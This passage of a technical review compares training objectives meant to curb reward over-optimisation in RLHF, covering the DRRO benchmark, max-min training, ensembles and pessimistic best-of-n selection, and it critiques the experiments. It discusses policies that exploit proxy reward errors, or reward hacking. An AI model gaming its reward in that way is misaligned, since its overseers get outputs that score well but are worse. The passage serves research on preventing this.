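More data can remove this loss of value. The value-robust policy switches to C once the ambiguity set excludes every world in which C is no better than A. If C is worth 1, people prefer it to A 62% of the time, and about 63 comparisons are enough to put that rate two standard errors above an even split. Pairs from the reference policy rarely compare C with A, so collecting 63 such comparisons takes over 5,000 pairs. Someone who suspects that C matters could request those 63 comparisons directly.

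When the proxy is accurate, robust training may reduce reward only slightly, even without new labels. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used a larger proxy that agreed with the held-out reward model on 95.2% of 5,000 pairs. Ordinary, value-robust and regret-robust training gave similar held-out rewards, so robustness had little to correct and did little harm.

### When greedy choice does as well as pessimism

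Lee and colleagues give regret bounds for a pessimistic learner and for a greedy one, which simply picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Let $\gamma$ be an upper bound on the standard deviation of the proxy's error under the reference policy, and for a policy that always gives one response to each prompt, let $C(\pi)$ be the average of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over its responses. The pessimistic learner maximises

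$$J_{\hat r}(\pi)-\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}.$$

Its regret is at most $2\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi^*)-1}$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward. The greedy bound replaces $C(\pi^*)$ with a coefficient that uses, for each prompt, the rarest of the responses that score highest under at least one candidate reward.

In the example, the candidates for the best response are A and C, so the greedy bound is $2\gamma\sqrt{99}$, or about $20\gamma$. If C is worthless, the best policy always gives A and the pessimistic bound is only $1.6\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.10$, the actual size of the error, the pessimistic learner scores A at 0.42 and C at 0.01. It picks A and has no regret, while the greedy learner picks C and has a regret of 0.5. If C is good, the best response is the rarest candidate, so the two bounds are equal. The greedy learner makes the right choice, and the pessimistic learner has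 a regret of 0.5 if it uses the same $\gamma$.

The bounds also coincide when the reference policy produces every response equally often, or when the same response is best under every candidate reward. With equal coverage, every response gets the same deduction, so the two learners make the same choice. Pessimism therefore helps only where coverage is uneven and the best response is among the better covered ones. For chatbots, the second condition is plausible if the starting model is already good, but less so for hard problems that the model rarely solves.

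Unlike the greedy learner, the pessimistic one also needs $\gamma$ and the reference policy's probabilities. For 1,000 prompts like the one in the example, with two ratings each and only two candidate rewards, Lee and colleagues' bound gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.38, nearly four times the actual error if C is worthless. If C is good, the pessimistic learner would switch to it only once $\gamma$ fell below 0.055, which takes about 49,000 prompts under the same bound.

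## Experiments that compare the objectives

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of these objectives. They trained the same small language model with ordinary, value-robust and regret-robust objectives, and the best regret-robust version outperformed the models trained with the other two. But they set the KL penalty to zero in every run, so the result is not evidence that regret-robust training beats a KL penalty.

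### The DRRO benchmark

The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a chat model with about half a billion parameters. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with human preference labels. The proxy was a 184-million-parameter reward model based on DeBERTa, a text-classification network, and the held-out reward model was a larger DeBERTa. Wang and colleagues used the held-out model to pick the better response in 20,000 pairs, then fine-tuned the proxy on those choices. Afterward, the two models agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 other pairs.

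Each run consisted of 300 policy updates, with 16 responses to each of 16 prompts per update, or about 77,000 responses per run. Every five updates, Wang and colleagues scored the policy on 512 prompts held out of training. The table gives the highest held-out reward each method reached, averaged over five seeds. Both reward columns show improvements over the initial model.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point |
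|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus and growing radius | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRRO, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

BSPO gives a low value to tokens that have low probability under a model of the preference data. InfoRM penalises responses whose compressed representation is unusual. GRPO and PPO have no safeguard here beyond the usual clipping of each update.

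Soft DRRO is the only safeguard in the table that beats plain PPO. The hard version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, follows the theory more literally but scores below both PPO and GRPO. DRO scores lowest even though its policy had moved about as far from the initial model as soft DRRO's, so KL distance alone doesn't explain the gap between DRO and soft DRRO.

Wang and colleagues also report the held-out reward minus the proxy reward, and soft DRRO has the smallest gap. But the two reward models use different scales, so the difference has no clear meaning. The ratio of the gains is a little better, because rescaling either model doesn't change the ranking of methods that share a proxy. The held-out gain is 57% of the proxy gain for soft DRRO, 51% for PPO and 45% for GRPO.

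Wang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with a weaker and a stronger proxy. The weaker one was the same small reward model without the fine-tuning, and it agreed with the held-out model on 73.6% of pairs. With this proxy, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods' held-out rewards spread further apart. With the stronger proxy, the methods finished close together. They show these results only as curves, without a table of peaks.

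### No KL penalty and unequal tuning

The original GRPO includes a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues defend removing it by citing recent large training runs that worked without one. However, the clearest of their examples used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems, where there is no learned proxy to over-optimise.

The benchmark does allow an indirect estimate of what a penalty could achieve. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. If that also holds here, GRPO with a well-tuned penalty would reach roughly GRPO's peak of 1.27, and soft DRRO would still lead by 0.16. That assumption is quite uncertain, because Gao and colleagues used a different setup and a penalty can change which responses the policy learns as well as how far it moves.

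The methods also received different amounts of tuning. Wang and colleagues tried five growth rates and four temperatures for soft DRRO with a growing radius, for a total of 20 combinations. Across all four versions of DRRO, they tried up to 40 combinations. They report a single setting for most of the baselines and no search for any of them. For example, the variance penalty in the ensemble has a weight of 1, and the InfoRM penalty has a weight of 0.01.

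DRRO's settings were tuned with the held-out model as the judge. The published curves come from later runs with the chosen settings, so a lucky run during the search probably doesn't explain the result. But a method that uses the best of 20 settings has a real advantage over one that uses the first setting tried. The held-out model also labelled the proxy's training data and determined the final ranking, so it was "held out" only in the sense that no policy update used its scores.

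### How a large radius changes the update

The fixed radius may explain much of DRO's poor result. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each of the 16 rewards in a group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The default radius was 40, while the proxy reward rose by less than 3 during training.

Suppose the 16 responses have nearly equal proxy rewards, and hard DRRO adds 40 to one of them. The standard deviation becomes about 9.7. After standardising, the chosen response has an advantage of 3.9 and the others have advantages of about $-0.26$, while a one-point difference in proxy reward changes the advantage by only 0.1. The update therefore mostly reinforces a single response. That response usually has a high proxy score, so training still follows the proxy to some extent.

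Value-robust training instead cuts the reward of the most probable response. If the code subtracts 40 from that response's reward, each update mainly makes the response less likely, however good it is, and differences between the other 15 responses in the group have almost no effect. A policy trained this way should do badly, but because of the large radius rather than the value-robust objective. With a radius of 2, the adjustment would contribute only about 0.5 to the standard deviation, and the proxy's scores would matter again.

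Soft DRRO's effect is harder to determine. Its bonus, as written, nearly disappears whenever a group contains one response that is far less probable than the rest. If that happened often, soft DRRO was close to plain GRPO for much of training, and something other than the bonus must explain its lead of 0.16. Logging the average size of the bonus would show whether this was the case.

### Reward-model ensembles

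Ensembles were the usual robust alternative to a KL penalty before these methods. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared a single proxy reward model with conservative ways of combining several. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the conservative scores almost eliminated over-optimisation. In PPO they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. The best version of the method therefore combined an ensemble with a KL penalty, whereas the DRRO benchmark tested ensembles without the penalty.

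In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members start from different pretraining runs than when they differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because sometimes all the members of an ensemble made the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues' ensemble is diverse in this sense, but its five members are small networks trained for only one pass over the labelled pairs. The single proxy used by GRPO is larger and had already been trained as a reward model before it was trained on those pairs. The ensemble's low score may therefore reflect worse members more than a worse way of combining them. Comparing the ensemble with and without the variance subtracted is fairer, because both versions use the same members. Subtracting the variance raised the peak from 0.94 to 1.00.

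### Max-min training on a language model

Liu and colleagues tested their max-min objective on a language model as well as on the control tasks. The objective assumes only that the true reward correlates with the proxy. The policy started from a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of preferences between answers to instructions. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward.

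The probability of each response can be computed directly from the language model, so this test needs no discriminator. One baseline was ORPO, which uses a chi-squared penalty. The other was the average of five reward models fine-tuned from the same 70-million-parameter model with different seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues found this to be the less effective of the two kinds of ensemble they compared.

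| Method | True reward | Gain over reference | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 15.97 | – | −0.29 |
| ORPO | 16.51 ± 0.07 | 0.54 | −0.23 ± 0.02 |
| Max-min | 16.32 ± 0.06 | 0.35 | −0.21 ± 0.01 |
| Ensemble | 16.12 ± 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.17 ± 0.01 |

ORPO has the highest true reward, and its lead over max-min is larger than the spread in either method's result. The methods rank in exactly the reverse order on proxy reward.

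However, Liu and colleagues ran ORPO with settings that Laidlaw and colleagues had chosen by true reward, whereas they chose max-min's correlation (0.4) mainly by worst-case score. The comparison therefore does not show which method would do better in practice.

They did not include a KL penalty either. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of this task, the best KL penalty gained 0.44 over the reference policy and the best chi-squared penalty gained 0.57. The chi-squared gain is close to ORPO's 0.54 here, which suggests that the two setups are comparable. If so, a well-tuned KL penalty would probably do about as well as max-min training, but this conclusion is tentative because the KL result varied by 0.27 between seeds.

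Max-min has the better worst-case reward, at −0.10 against −1.84 for ORPO, but these scores conflict with the true rewards in the same results. The worst-case reward is calculated from the policy's proxy reward, its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy and the assumed correlation. Solving for the divergence gives $2D_{\chi^2}\approx0.93$ for max-min and 5.6 for ORPO. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any reward can then improve by at most $\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}}$ standard deviations, measured under the reference policy, which is about 1.0 for max-min and 2.4 for ORPO. Liu and colleagues report true-reward improvements of 5.4 and 8.3 standard deviations, which exceed these limits.

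One possible cause is that the estimated divergence is too low because the sample of eight answers per prompt missed rare responses whose probability had risen a great deal. Another is that the true reward was normalised by something smaller than its standard deviation over individual responses. Neither would affect the unnormalised rewards in the table, but the worst-case scores depend on the divergence, so those scores are weak evidence for max-min training.

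### Pessimism in best-of-$n$ sampling

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a form of pessimism that requires no policy training. They sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose the one with the highest proxy score after subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity.

To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small network to predict a hidden layer of the reward model on ordinary answers from the same language model. The network learns to do this well for typical answers and makes larger errors on unusual ones. If $\alpha(y)$ is the squared error on answer $y$, the method picks the answer with the highest

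$$\hat r(y)-\lambda\,\alpha(y).$$

This is the lowest reward in an interval of half-width $\lambda\alpha(y)$ around the proxy, so the method is a value-robust objective whose ambiguity set is wide for unusual answers. Unlike sets derived from comparison counts, this set can be computed for an answer that nobody has compared with another.

The true reward here is whether the final answer is correct, so no held-out reward model is needed. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). Yu and colleagues trained the unfamiliarity network only on GSM8K prompts.

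| Choose by | GSM8K: peak | GSM8K: 512 answers | MATH-500: peak | MATH-500: 512 answers | BigBench-Hard: peak | BigBench-Hard: 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raises the peak by about 3 percentage points and the accuracy at 512 answers by nearly 10. Pessimism therefore doesn't lower the peak here, as it did in the DRRO benchmark. Choosing the best of 512 answers moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most 5.2, so serious over-optimisation can happen at a far smaller divergence than the 27 to 45 at which the methods in that benchmark peaked. A KL limit that is safe for one proxy may be much too loose for another.

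On the two harder datasets, ignoring the proxy works best. The proxy is so unreliable on them that the method's advantage comes from choosing typical answers. Some of the benefit may also come from better formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer that the proxy scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and lacked the required answer line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The answer ranked first under the penalty was short, correct and properly formatted.

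The penalty's weight matters, but it doesn't need precise tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 answers was 80% to 81% when unfamiliarity had between 60% and 80% of the weight. When the predictor's target was a random network instead of the reward model's hidden layer, accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictor networks matched the hidden layer more closely but gave lower accuracy, because they also predicted it well for unusual answers. So the prediction error is a useful warning sign, but the interval it defines isn't guaranteed to contain the true reward. Yu and colleagues' proof that the method beats ordinary best-of-$n$ covers only a simplified linear model.

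They compare their method with chi-squared-regularised sampling mainly in words. They consider the chi-squared method too conservative because, although it stops accuracy from falling as $n$ grows, it struggles to beat ordinary best-of-$n$ with the best choice of $n$. Hsu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. A direct comparison on the same answers would take little compute, because neither method requires retraining the language model.

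### What peak reward leaves out

When the regrets of two methods are measured against the same comparator, the comparator's reward cancels out of the difference between them. A gap in held-out reward is therefore also a gap in regret, to the extent that the held-out reward model is right. This comparison can identify the method with less regret, but it cannot measure how much regret either method has, so it cannot test whether a regret bound is tight or even true.

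A more serious problem with peak reward is that it measures the policy at its best, before over-optimisation has done much damage, and a developer can stop there only with access to the true reward. In the running example with C worthless, gradually weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward from 0.30 to about 0.41 and then lowers it towards zero, but a table of peaks would show only the 0.41. Comparing peaks therefore favours methods that learn quickly and then fail over slower but safer ones, which may partly explain why so many safeguards lost to plain PPO in the DRRO benchmark.

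Average results also don't test a worst-case guarantee. Each of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks has one proxy and one held-out model, and the five seeds repeat only the policy training. Variation across seeds therefore reflects randomness in that training, while robust objectives protect against errors in the proxy. Similarly, testing the example only when C is good would show regret-robust training with a radius of 1 beating value-robust training, but the ranking reverses if C is worthless.

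The held-out models also have limits. In the DRRO benchmark, the proxy and the held-out model are both DeBERTa models, and the held-out model was trained on HH-RLHF, which also supplied the prompts. If both models score long or confident answers higher than people would, training can exploit that bias and still raise the held-out reward. The policies are also very small by current standards, at half a billion parameters, and a stronger policy might exploit errors in the proxy that these cannot.

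### A fairer test

A better experiment would use the same optimiser and proxies for four objectives: a KL penalty, a chi-squared penalty, value-robust training and regret-robust training. A plain GRPO baseline would show whether any of them helps. The two robust objectives should use the same ambiguity set, preferably one weighted by the reference policy.

Each objective would get the same number of tuning runs, say 20. The experimenters could choose among an objective's runs by buying a few hundred fresh comparisons from a judge not used in the final evaluation. This setup is closer to what a company can do than either unlimited access to the true reward or none. It would also test how easy each objective is to tune, which matters as much in practice as its best possible result.

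Researchers should retrain the proxy many times on independently sampled labels and run every objective against each version. If a failure affects one in ten proxies, there is a 59% chance that it won't appear in a sample of five, but only a 12% chance that it won't appear in a sample of 20. With 20 proxies, researchers can report the average regret and the regret on the worst few, which is closer to what the robust objectives are designed to keep low.

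Comparing the policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy would separate the effect of the direction in which an objective moves the policy from the effect of how far it moves it. Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiment did not do this. KL can also stay small when a rare response becomes far more likely. The chi-squared divergence would be large in that case, but it is hard to estimate from samples. A more practical option is to also report how often the policy gives responses that are, for example, a million times more likely than under the reference policy.

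Experimenters should fix the length of training in advance and report the final reward as well as the peak. Scoring the responses with several held-out reward models from different families, and a subset with human judges, would make the ranking less likely to depend on one model's quirks.

The experiments also need a comparator to measure regret. A convenient one is the policy that draws 64 responses from the reference policy and returns the one the final judge picks as best. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 3.2 and its coverage coefficient is about 32, so the single-policy bounds give a definite limit on regret against it. If a policy's regret against this comparator exceeds its bound, at least one of the bound's assumptions is false.

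With 20 tuning runs and 20 proxies for each of the four objectives, the experiment takes 160 training runs, plus a few for plain GRPO. Wang and colleagues' main table required 45 runs, plus a search over up to 40 settings, so at their scale this is perhaps twice the work. If GRPO with a tuned KL penalty also reached 1.43, the regret bonus would have no demonstrated advantage. If value-robust training had a lower average but did much better on the worst proxies, it would be working as intended, but a table of average peaks would not show this.
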